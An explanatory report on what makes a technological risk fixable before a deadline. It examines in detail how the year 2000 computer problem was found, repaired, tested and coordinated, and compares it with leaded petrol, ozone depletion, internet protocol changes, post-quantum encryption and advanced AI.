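# What makes a technological risk fixable before a deadline

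## The question, the conditions and the cases

Some technological dangers go away only if many organisations each repair their own equipment before the harm arrives. In the late 1990s, governments and companies in more than 170 countries repaired computer programs that stored the year as two digits and could have treated 2000 as 1900. When 2000 arrived, the failures were minor. By contrast, physicians warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, when companies first sold it, but the last country to stop selling it for cars, Algeria, did so only in 2021.

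In both cases the remedy was known. Programmers knew how to correct a date, and refiners knew how to make petrol without lead. The explanation may instead lie in the timetable, or in who paid for the repair and who gained from it. The answer matters for unfinished repairs, such as replacing encryption that quantum computers could break, and for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

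### Terms

Remediation means finding the parts of existing systems that would cause harm and repairing or replacing them. The faulty programs or engines are already in use, and each has an owner, who often has to find the fault before anyone can fix it.

A risk is tractable when feasible extra effort, applied in time, would remove much of it, whether or not anyone makes that effort. Leaded petrol, for example, was a tractable risk for most of the time it was in use. Coordination is the work of getting many separate parties to act in ways that fit together, which no owner can do alone. For example, a bank that had repaired its programs perfectly by 1 January 2000 still needed a working telephone line.

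Deadlines differ in who or what sets them. An intrinsic deadline, such as that of the year 2000 problem (often called Y2K), is a date set by the hazard itself, which no one can postpone.

An imposed deadline comes from a law, treaty, company or standards body, and the people who set it can move it. The US government has such a deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and digital signatures designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that an executive order had brought the date forward from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. According to the PostQuantum.com guide *NIST IR 8547* (2024, updated June 2026), the 2030 date applies only to the government's high-value and high-impact systems, and the rest have until 2035. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration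 Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counted 162 such dates across 24 jurisdictions and noted that regulators keep choosing earlier ones.

An estimated deadline underlies all of these. It is a forecast of when a hazard will arrive, and it shifts with new evidence. Specialists use "Q-Day" to mean the day when a quantum computer becomes powerful enough to break today's encryption, and *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) explains the term for business readers. Nobody knows when Q-Day will come. The executive order changed the year by which agencies must be ready, but it didn't affect when such a computer will exist.

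### The conditions

People who explain why some repairs succeed usually start with a known date. It lets managers work backwards to set a budget and a starting month, and makes the work harder to postpone. A National Academies study of how the US Air Force handled the year 2000 problem describes how a fixed deadline affected people who could not quantify the risk. They tolerated less risk, in some organisations none, and went after every fault they could identify or even theorise. A date has little effect while it is far off. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, traces the first published warning about the year 2000 problem to the computer scientist Robert Bemer in 1971, and finds that the concern caught on only when the turn of the century was a few years away.

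Owners also need to know what to change and be able to check before the deadline whether the change worked. For the year 2000 problem, they could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. In *Y2K*, a forum discussion written after the COVID-19 pandemic that compares the two, one participant thought this must have been the decisive factor, because each owner could easily see what would happen if they did nothing. The discussion also noted that the fault had no adversary, so a repaired program stayed repaired, whereas a virus mutates. These opinions were formed in hindsight, but they identify a further condition, which is that the repair has to last.

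The third condition is that incentives favour acting. They do when a party that pays for the repair gains more than it spends, whether by avoiding harm or in some other way. The parties need not share a motive. In *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation*, Bosch (2017) observes that governments, industry and international organisations cooperated despite quite different motives, even during the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir.

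The year 2000 coordinators gave a different account. The United Nations and the World Bank had backed a small office in Washington to connect the national programmes. In its final report, that office, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), attributed the cooperation to a common threat and to dependence across borders. A common threat gives each country a reason to learn from the others, because they are working on the same fault, while dependence gives it a reason to help them, because its own repairs are worth little if a supplier or neighbour fails. Lead in petrol was a common threat with little such dependence, since a country could clear most of the lead from its own streets whatever its neighbours burned.

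The coordinators knew the work firsthand, but they were also explaining their own success. Bosch reached similar conclusions but was one of four outside reviewers of their report, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Both rest on a single case, in which all five conditions held at once.

### The cases

Other cases have some of the conditions and lack others, which is the reason for setting them beside the year 2000 problem.

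Ozone depletion was a common threat with no intrinsic deadline, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 imposed one by setting dates for cutting the chemicals responsible. Climate change is a natural comparison because it also involves a shared atmosphere, though the substitutes affect much more of the economy. Leaded petrol went decades without a deadline. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), a quick review of some twenty historical efforts to head off a danger, describes the solution to leaded petrol as relatively straightforward and the main barriers as political.

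Changes to internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, are a case of strong dependence and little menace. The operators of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, set 1 January 1983 as the date for one such change. A later change, from the addressing system IPv4 to its successor IPv6, had no common date and has run for decades. Software flaws resemble the year 2000 problem in almost every way, except that they have no fixed date and attackers exploit them. In CIO's *Shared Problems, Shared Solutions*, Bruce McConnell, who had directed the coordinators' office, described information security as "like Y2K without a fixed date".

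The replacement of encryption has both an estimated deadline and imposed ones. It also has a known fix, though confidence in that fix can change. Otto reported in December 2026 that new results from the AI company Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards, but had not produced a practical break. Advanced AI lacks most of the listed conditions. It has no agreed date, and no one has a dependable method of alignment, that is, of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It may be acquiring the mutual dependence, because, as Loeb points out, companies are building AI into the same finance, telecommunications and energy systems that worried people in 1999.

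Roughly, then, the conditions fall out like this:

| Case | Date | Known, checkable fix | Incentive to act | Common threat | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Intrinsic | Yes | Strong | Yes | Strong |
| Ozone layer | Imposed | Partly, at signing | Grew with time | Yes | Strong |
| Climate change | Imposed targets | Partly | Weak for many | Yes, unevenly | Strong |
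| Leaded petrol | None for decades | Yes | Weak for sellers | Yes | Weak |
| Internet protocols | Imposed in 1983, none for IPv6 | Yes | Weak for early movers | Little | Strong |
| Software flaws | None | One flaw at a time | Mixed | Yes | Strong |
| Encryption | Estimated and imposed | Yes, with some doubt | Mixed | Yes | Strong |
| Advanced AI | Estimates only | No | Mixed, with pressure to race | Disputed | Growing |

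### Inferring causes from a few cases

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases can fill at most eight of them. The political scientist Arend Lijphart called this the problem of "many variables, small N", where N is the number of cases. According to notes on his *Comparative politics and the comparative method*, he settled on two remedies: find many more cases and use statistics, or pick a few cases so alike that few variables are left. Neither is fully available here, because there have not been hundreds of worldwide technical repairs, and those that have happened are not much alike.

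The usual way of reasoning from a handful of cases goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. His method of agreement is to look for the one circumstance that all instances of an outcome share. A set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of four students who go to the school nurse after eating different lunches with only coleslaw in common, which suggests that the coleslaw made them sick. But students who ate it and felt fine had no reason to see the nurse, and if there were two hundred of them, the inference would be much weaker.

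In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) showed how far this can mislead serious scholars. Several had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all of them kept trade unions weak, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (unions banned, wholly controlled or met with severe violence) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. In a sample from East Asia alone, the figure was 56 per cent and repression seemed to help, because choosing a region that happened to be growing fast had biased the result in the same way as choosing fast-growing countries.

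This report could make the same mistake if it covered only the year 2000 problem and ozone depletion. Both threatened everyone, so a reader might conclude that common threats get repaired, even though software flaws and climate change also threaten everyone and remain unsolved.

Selective memory makes the sample less representative still, because writers return more often to dangers that people repaired, which make complete stories with a lesson, than to those that were never resolved. AI Impacts found its cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty for leads, and one researcher then spent about half an hour on each. That is a sensible way to begin, but it will mostly find efforts somebody already thought worth describing. A list of successes also cannot answer the question in an earlier AI Impacts page, *Examples of early action on risks*: if few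 early efforts against unfamiliar dangers have succeeded, is it because such efforts tend to fail or because hardly anyone makes them?

Another difficulty is that the conditions tend to occur together. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) explains that Mill's methods work only if each possible cause can occur without the others. Imposed deadlines tend to violate this requirement, because legislators and treaty negotiators are more willing to set a date when engineers tell them that a substitute exists, and companies object less when the substitute is cheap. An easy fix may therefore explain both why a repair succeeded and why it was given a deadline. An intrinsic deadline avoids this problem, since nobody chose the year 2000 because the programs were ready for it.

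Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists what else a researcher must assume to infer causes from a few cases by Mill's methods: that a cause always produces its effect rather than just making it more likely, that there are no measurement errors, that the outcome has only one cause, and that causes do not alter one another's effects. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for deadlines, because a deadline may have a large effect if a fix exists and none otherwise.

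If a condition only makes a fix more likely, a single counterexample is weak evidence against it. Sekhon makes this point in response to Geddes, who used a set of countries to challenge the claim that foreign threats cause revolutions. Sekhon argues that the same data support the claim if it means that threats make revolutions more likely. Similarly, setting a date could still help even though leaded petrol eventually ended in countries that had set no early date.

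Researchers also have to decide what counts as "repaired in time". The abstract of *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes about such bias often depend on how researchers conceive of the outcome and what they compare it with. A hole in the ozone layer had already opened over Antarctica when countries signed the treaty in 1987, so they acted in time to prevent much worse damage but too late to prevent all of it. The year 2000 problem is harder to judge, because a disaster that was prevented can't be measured. The coordinators conceded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known", and people still argue over how much of the work was necessary.

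Comparing cases can still rule out some explanations. Leaded petrol had a simple fix but no deadline, and it lasted for most of a century, which shows that a simple fix does not guarantee adoption. The 1983 ARPANET protocol change and the move to IPv6 come closer to what Mill called the method of difference, in which two cases match in everything except one circumstance. In both, operators had to replace a working protocol with a better one, but only the ARPANET change had a common date. The cases also differ in size and control, since ARPANET had a few hundred computers under one authority, while IPv6 has had to spread across billions of devices with no single authority over them.

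A single case can also be compared with itself at different times. The deadline and the basic fault in the year 2000 problem stayed the same from Bemer's warning in 1971 to the end of 1999, but the amount of work people put into it changed enormously. Whatever prompted that work must also have changed. Possible causes include the approaching deadline, early failures in programs that processed future dates, cheaper tools, and pressure from auditors and customers.

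## How the year 2000 computer problem was repaired

### The fault

A program that works out someone's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year. In 1999, a program that stored years as two digits subtracted 50 from 99 and correctly found that a person born in 1950 was 49. In 2000, the same program subtracted 50 from 00 and got minus 50. Loeb, who gives this example, writes that some programs would keep running because they didn't need the date for anything important, others would accept the wrong number and spread it through a database, and others would stop working. Nobody could predict how a particular system would respond, so someone had to check each one.

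Comparisons went wrong too, because 00 comes before 99. A credit card that expired in 2000 looked a century out of date. Two-digit years could also make a person look a century too young. In 1992, Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88". *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes this case and many more technical ones. Martyn Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international year 2000 services for several years in the 1990s, so he saw the work closely and also had a commercial interest in it.

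Owners had to look for several related faults at once. The clock chip in many personal computers counted only the last two digits of the year. The century was stored in separate memory, normally as 19, and the chip never changed it, so after midnight on 31 December 1999 the computer's date became 1900. Its operating system, DOS, accepted only years from 1980 to 2099, so it substituted a date in 1980. The owner could often fix this by setting the date once by hand. One version of the start-up software from 1994 and 1995 reset the clock to 1994 every time the computer started, and no other program could override it. The owner had to replace the start-up software or the whole machine.

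Factories and large buildings relied on programmable logic controllers, small computers that run machinery. Most of them also used two-digit years, and their programs often had no documentation. In a 1999 bulletin that Thomas quotes, the international coordinators expected many controllers to be unaffected, but warned that the rest tended to fail catastrophically. A backup controller would not help, because it had the same design and would fail at the same moment.

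Leap years also caused trouble. Every fourth year is a leap year, except years divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who knew about the exception for years divisible by 100, but not that it excluded those divisible by 400, got 2000 wrong, though those who knew only the four-year rule got it right. A leap-year error had already closed an aluminium plant. Its control software subtracted the number of days so far in the year from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day, the result was 0, which the program could not accept, and the control system shut down and damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time to switch to manual control.

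### Why programmers used two digits

Leaving the century out of dates made sense at first because it saved space. In the early 1960s, memory for an IBM 7094 computer cost about $1 per byte, enough for one character, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Programmers entered programs and data on punched cards, which held 80 characters each. Dropping the "19" from five dates saved ten characters, an eighth of a card. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs long before he ran the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had been proud of saving space this way and that it had never occurred to him that the programs would last more than a few years.

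Official standards then formalized the two-digit year. A 1968 US federal standard, FIPS PUB 4, represented dates with six digits, two of them for the year, but allowed four-digit years when the information covered more than one century. A 1971 national standard also allowed programmers to shorten the year where the century was implied. Robert Bemer's 1971 comment on these standards was a mild warning that "extreme caution should be exercised" with two-digit years. In 1979 he warned more explicitly that programs might fail "from ambiguity in the year 2000".

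By the late 1990s, memory cost around $1 per million bytes, so programmers no longer needed two-digit years to save space. They kept using them because new programs had to exchange data with old ones. As long as other programs used two digits, a new program that used four had to convert every date it sent or received, which cost extra money and brought no benefit until the century ended.

### Finding and ranking the faults

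Owners needed a definition of "repaired" before they could ask for it in a contract. The British standards body BSI published one in January 1997 as four rules. The system must run without interruption whatever the current date. Date calculations must behave consistently before, during and after 2000. The century must be stated or follow unambiguously from a rule. The system must treat 2000 as a leap year. Contracts and audit standards increasingly cited these rules, so buyer and seller could check a system against the same list.

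The work began with an inventory of everything that might contain a date, which was difficult to compile. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, and the US Department of Defense didn't know how many critical systems it had, according to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Many companies had also lost track of their source code, the human-readable version of a program that a programmer needs in order to change it. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental heads of IT from a large British group, and not one was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had typically kept corrected versions in their own directories, without documentation, and had since left.

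The next step was triage, in which each organisation identified the systems it could not do without and repaired those first. Most companies aimed to finish by December 1998, leaving a year to spare. But the Senate committee concluded in February 1999 that most affected industries had started too late, and that many organisations could now only try to keep their essential functions running.

Organisations had to rank their risks to decide what to repair first, and many had not done so. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Year 2000 Problem* (1997) used questionnaires from 74 government agencies. Most had begun an inventory, but few had ranked their risks systematically or tested their systems thoroughly. Fewer than half could estimate what the repairs would cost. In most agencies the IT unit was in charge, so nobody paid enough attention to whether suppliers outside computing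 would be ready. With two years left, the auditors thought it might be too late for some agencies to reduce their risks substantially.

### Four digits or a window

The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits in programs, files and databases. Four-digit years were unambiguous and easy to maintain, but the repair was expensive because every connected system had to change consistently, sometimes along a whole supply chain.

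Windowing was cheaper than changing the stored dates. It gave the program a rule for working out the century. The programmer chose a pivot, such as 50, and the program then read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. In the year 00, it calculated the age of a person born in 50 as 2000 − 1950 = 50. It calculated the length of a loan that ran from 98 to 05 as 2005 − 1998 = 7 years, where the unrepaired program would have calculated 05 − 98 = −93.

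A window covers a hundred years, here 1950 to 2049, and the program misreads any date outside it by a century. It reads a birth year of 1949, stored as 49, as 2049, so in 2000 it calculates that person's age as minus 49. Choosing a lower pivot solves this but makes the window end sooner. With a pivot of 20, the window covers 1920 to 2019, and a 30-year mortgage taken out in 2000 appears to end in 1930. Connected systems also need the same pivot. If one bank uses 50 and another uses 20, the second will read a payment the first scheduled for 2035 as due in 1935. Thomas adds that programmers could easily overlook a place where the rule was needed.

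Programmers could also move all dates back 28 years, let the program calculate within the twentieth century, and move the results forward again. This worked because 2000 had the same calendar as 1972, including the leap day. Another method was to store years in binary. Two bytes can hold only a hundred different years if each contains a decimal digit, but more than 65,000 if the program uses all their bits, so the full year fitted into the old space.

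Many companies replaced whole systems instead of repairing them. They usually gave in to the temptation to add features, the projects overran, and they had to cut testing short to meet the deadline. Thomas, who was an expert witness in the court case that followed, describes an Australian utility company that couldn't issue accurate bills or collect direct debits after a troubled replacement. The company ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

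A window only postpones the fault, and in 2000 the Senate committee warned of problems as pivot years approached. In January 2020, several news outlets reported that the first windows had run out. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* covered reports that blamed repairs with a pivot of 20, but there is little evidence for this.

In the best-known example, about 14,000 of New York's parking meters stopped taking cards. According to CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*, the city blamed an "established end date" of 1 January 2020 that the vendor, Flowbird, had never updated. That would be a missed expiry date, which is a different fault from misreading 2020 as 1920. Flowbird said in New York City DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020) that an anti-fraud setting had disabled card payments. In *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*,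 the security writer Ducklin also doubted the link to Y2K, because he had read that the trouble began on 2 January and a century error should have struck on 1 January. That argument fails because Flowbird put the start at 1 January, but the company's explanation still suggests that a date window was not the cause.

The Register (2020) suspected that a window caused a letter from the UK's vehicle licensing agency to be printed with the year 1920. A window with a pivot of 20 would read the two-digit year 20 as 1920, but the agency called the date a printing blip.

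Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* documents a definite case in software that collects and searches the records computers produce. The software recognised two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1, so its range ended with 2019. Because the company started in 2003, the fault was a new use of the same shortcut rather than an old repair that had expired. The correction adds 2 to the permitted first digits, which extends the range to the end of 2029.

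### Setting the clocks forward

Engineers at the Millennium Dome in London set the clock on its systems to five minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999. When the clock reached midnight, so many error messages appeared that they ran off the screen before anyone could read them.

In mid-1997, Chrysler shut down its assembly plant at Sterling Heights and turned its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked up, so no one could enter or leave, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility reportedly set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting the reactor to run normally. The computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor.

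The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers. Only 83, about a tenth, used dates, and about three of those (4 per cent) had faults that would have mattered in 2000. Kraft nevertheless treated every controller as critical, because one that cooks food for the wrong time can make people ill, and the company must destroy any batch it can't vouch for. It had to test all 832 to find the few that needed repair.

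Thomas reports all three tests second-hand. The accounts of Chrysler and Kraft come from the international coordinators, and the Chrysler account quotes the company's chairman, Robert Eaton. The Swedish story comes from a website that collected such reports. It deserves more caution, because the Senate committee found the internet full of rumours about massive test failures that turned out to be gross misstatements.

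As test results accumulated, forecasters expected far fewer failures in embedded chips, the processors built into equipment. Around the end of 1998, they expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips to fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent. Testing equipment with its clock set forward had given owners a list of faults and better information about which equipment was safe.

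Testing could itself cause problems. Archives of IT, a collection of interviews with people from the British computer industry, includes a warning that setting a clock forward could make software licences expire or delete programs. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during year 2000 testing on 29 December 1999. Testing one machine also revealed little about its connections with others, so telephone companies tested whether their networks would still work together.

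Nobody could prove that a search had found every problem, so organisations also planned for failure. They prepared to run equipment by hand and put extra staff on standby over the new year. The US government opened a centre where roughly 175 to 200 people tracked each sector's status as green, yellow or red, and the federal emergency agency had about 800 staff on duty. Some countries had started so late that such plans were all they had. Others turned their clocks back, as Iraq did for its oil export pipeline, which kept equipment running but still left it needing a permanent repair later.

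### How attention turned into work

Technical staff knew about the problem well before the people who controlled their budgets. In May 1995, a survey of 535 British public and private organisations found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of it, but only 15 per cent of senior managers were. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Early failures helped to change this. The consultancy Cap Gemini tracked 128 large US companies and found that 7 per cent had experienced a year 2000 failure by December 1997 and 37 per cent by March 1998. But one company's failure does not oblige others to act, and much of the pressure came from outsiders who could penalize them for not acting.

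Auditors were among the most effective at getting companies to repair their systems. By 1997, most audit firms had told their clients to have their critical systems certified, because otherwise the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the assumption that the business would continue. Directors, who could put off a request from the IT department for another year but not their accounts, demanded assurances from suppliers, and a flurry of repairs and replacements followed. Some suppliers exploited this by forcing customers into needless upgrades, and a few refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock.

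Customers and business partners also applied pressure. When Visa found that about 10 per cent of card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999, it asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards temporarily. This protected shoppers but did not fix the machines. A year after its first deadline, Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide still had the fault. It prepared to fine the banks every month until they corrected it, which gave them a financial reason to stop delaying. Thomas gives the maximum fine as £10,000 a month in one place and £100,000 in another.

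Disclosure rules were less successful. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected public companies to tell investors about their readiness. In November 1997, Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill to make the SEC require more disclosure, and the SEC increased its efforts, but the filings of March 1998 were still disappointing. Many companies indicated privately to Senate staff that they would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. More companies mentioned the problem later that year, but often gave little detail. The committee doubted that companies could be relied on to assess their own readiness.

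Companies also kept quiet because they feared lawsuits. Some estimates put the possible cost of litigation at more than $1 trillion, and test results that a company shared might later be used as evidence against it. Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith. It also eased the worry that competitors who exchanged information would break antitrust law. A second act, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged the parties to repair the fault before going to court.

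It is hard to tell how much repair work each of these measures prompted, because they overlapped and the deadline was approaching throughout. In early 1999, 95 per cent of US banks, thrifts and credit unions had satisfactory ratings from federal regulators, while more than 90 per cent of doctors' offices had yet to address the problem. Both groups faced the same deadline, so the deadline alone cannot explain the difference. Regulation probably explains part of it, and the committee found the heavily regulated financial industries furthest ahead. But banks also had more money and far more date calculations than doctors' offices did.

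### National and international coordination

Some preparations required knowledge of several industries, which no single company had. Bennett wrote to President Clinton in November 1997 to suggest a national leader for the effort, and three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen. The council set up more than 20 working groups, each led by a federal agency and including trade associations from the industry concerned. Companies now had to consider more than their own repairs, and telephone companies, banks and power companies began to examine one another's readiness and publish what they found.

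Congress kept up the pressure on federal agencies, which Representative Stephen Horn graded in quarterly report cards. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI, recalls that the Department of Defense usually scored an F or a D minus. In Britain, a public-private body called Taskforce 2000 began raising awareness of the problem in 1996. The government elected in 1997 added a second body, Action 2000, and later increased its budget from £1 million to £17 million.

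International coordination came late. The United Nations first brought national representatives together in December 1998, when about 120 countries sent delegates. Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". A World Bank survey released the following month found that only 54 of 139 developing countries had a national programme, and 21 were taking concrete steps to repair their systems.

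The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center, which opened in February 1999, helped national coordinators learn from one another but made no repairs itself. It sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days and organised 45 regional conferences. A country just starting could find out which equipment others had already tested and cleared. Developed countries provided over $100 million in direct assistance, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second UN meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all of them had mounted a serious national effort.

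### What failed

Some failures occurred before 2000 began. In the last days of December 1999, card machines that HSBC had supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards because the machines checked dates four working days ahead, which fell in 2000. Retailers estimated their lost sales at $5 million.

After the rollover, the Senate committee compiled a long list of failures from dozens of countries. It could not verify each failure or confirm that the date change had caused it. The list is also incomplete, because companies and governments gained nothing by reporting their own mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Australia and Germany, reported no incidents on the coordinators' website, although reliable news services had described incidents there.

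Most of the failures were small, and many were arithmetic errors. Websites gave the year as 19100, because a program had counted from 99 to 100 and then put 19 in front. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer calculated that a film was a hundred years overdue. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900. The US health programme Medicare made $50 million of payments a day late. Some shops charged customers' cards more than once because they had not installed a free upgrade.

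Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the Senate committee lists none. The committee does list minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants, problems with monitoring and data systems in several other countries, and one serious loss of output, a 45 per cent cut at a Ukrainian plant. Its version is safer to rely on because Thomas's source is a news report that has since disappeared from the web.

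Repairs caused some of the worst problems. Because of a faulty fix, the Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and its attempt to correct the fault left it with very little data from five satellites for several days. In Milwaukee, the telephone company updated its software to prepare for 2000 and introduced so many errors into the government listings that it agreed to reprint that part of the directory.

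Unlike these failures, one in Britain was not obvious. Nine hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to help identify pregnancies with a high risk of Down's syndrome, which depends on the mother's age. The system had worked correctly for ten years, but from January 2000 it got the women's ages wrong. It kept running and its results looked plausible, but more than 150 women received incorrect ones. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies were being born with Down's syndrome.

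## Whether the year 2000 repairs were needed

Most of the failures in January 2000 were small, and many people concluded that the danger had been small too. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had written sceptical newspaper columns before 2000, makes the fullest argument for that view in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems and had some side benefits, but argues that most of the money was wasted and that the evidence for this was decisive by mid-1999.

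### Quiggin's case

Quiggin's alternative was fix on failure, which means repairing a system only when it breaks. Organisations already treat most software faults this way. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers add an independent backup or a safe default, such as level-crossing gates that drop when the power fails. Quiggin also doubted that embedded chips relied on correct dates, because a machine whose chips did would stop as soon as a battery change reset the date.

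Quiggin's main example was Italy. Its official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and it confined repairs to critical systems. In November the British group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Eastern Europe had none either, although, according to Quiggin, people there almost entirely ignored the problem because they had more pressing ones. Western governments had planned to evacuate diplomatic staff from some of these countries. They quietly dropped several of the plans in late 1999, although Quiggin saw little sign of further repairs there.

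Quiggin found similar evidence among small firms. The US President's Council had worried that many of the country's 23 million small businesses were unprepared, but it heard of few failures among them. It explained that firms rarely report problems they fix quickly. In surveys before the date, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already experienced year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin took this to mean that most small businesses had repaired their systems only when they failed, and that this approach had worked.

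Quiggin also argued against the forecasters using their own forecasts. Failures should have been spread over time, because accounting programs look ahead and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of 2000. On those figures, 2000 would bring almost twice as many failures as 1999 (65 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.9). Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so applying this ratio gave Quiggin a best estimate of zero for 2000, even without further repairs.

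The lack of critical failures in 1999 is weaker evidence about 2000 than it looks. If such failures are independent and a year like 1999 produces three on average, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so a clean record doesn't rule out five or six in 2000. Programmers had also been repairing these systems for years, so a quiet 1999 might have justified stopping work then, but it could not show that the earlier work had been unnecessary.

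### A university's survey

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, reached a similar view before the date. The threat had earlier been one of his reasons for buying a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 per cent, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20 per cent. On 11 December 1999 he reported in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) what his university had since found in its own systems.

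The University of Cambridge has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treat patients, operate particle accelerators and house students. Anderson therefore used it as a sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Most of its systems were fine. Most of the faulty ones needed only their dates reset in January, and others had faults users could ignore. One heart recorder would print the wrong date on tapes that doctors interpreted straight away. The university had to replace a few systems, but none would have caused a catastrophe if staff had discovered the fault only in January. If an electronic door control failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour.

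Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted, and that the average small business owner who did nothing "has probably acted quite rationally". But his survey also shows that doing little was safe because manufacturers had delivered software patches in time for some major equipment, including scanners, that would otherwise have failed. He was less confident about banks. In 1986 he had worked for one that installed accounting software that used two-digit years, despite a warning from its security manager, and later spent a fortune correcting the fault.

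### How late starters caught up

Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries in Quiggin's comparison did more than he thought, and did it cheaply. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, repairing a large business program cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, the price fell to a few cents as automated tools got better at correcting dates. At three cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line program would cost about $9,000, down from at least $300,000.

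Late starters could also use other people's test results. Stuart Umpleby, a management researcher, attended a conference of year 2000 managers in late January 2000. In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001), he reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks. A finding about one product could therefore help operators in many countries.

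He also heard an explanation for Italy. The national coordinator, appointed in late 1998, had no office, staff or budget for several months. But when the coordinator began checking with key utilities, he was told, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with the utilities, and nobody had told the government. Analysts abroad didn't know either, and one told Computerworld in 1999 that it was "ridiculous" to think Italy and Spain were suddenly ready.

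Repairs may also help explain why the evacuation plans were abandoned. By November 1999, US embassies had learned from multinationals that local utilities were in good shape. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European organisations had helped local engineers repair essential equipment, and staff ran some power stations by hand. So neither Italy nor Eastern Europe shows what would have happened without repairs.

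Two other replies help the defenders less. The Senate committee found that most repairs abroad were temporary, because owners had set their clocks back. That explains how a country could get ready in weeks, but it also means a cheap remedy was enough wherever a machine ran normally on the wrong date. Governments and companies also left many failures unreported. Yet if staff fixed a fault before customers noticed, the policy of repairing systems only when they failed had worked. That policy does not work when nobody notices the fault, as with the British hospital software that gave pregnant women plausible but wrong results.

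Quiggin gave two replies to the claim that late starters could "piggyback" on American work. If safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, he argued, one country's checks could not protect another. And if piggybacking did work, perhaps Australia should have copied Italy and waited. His first point underrates shared information, because once one owner has shown that a model of controller has no date fault, other owners of that model can skip that check. The second is harder to answer. Australia might well have saved money by waiting, but only because others started early and paid for the tools and tests that everyone later used. In 1996, prices were also forecast to rise, so anyone who waited risked paying more.

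### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows the total. The estimates below come mostly from the Senate committee's final report. The coordinators supplied the private-sector figure, and Enterprise Systems Journal's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998) reported the early projection by IDC, a market research firm.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | United States | About $100 billion |
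| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
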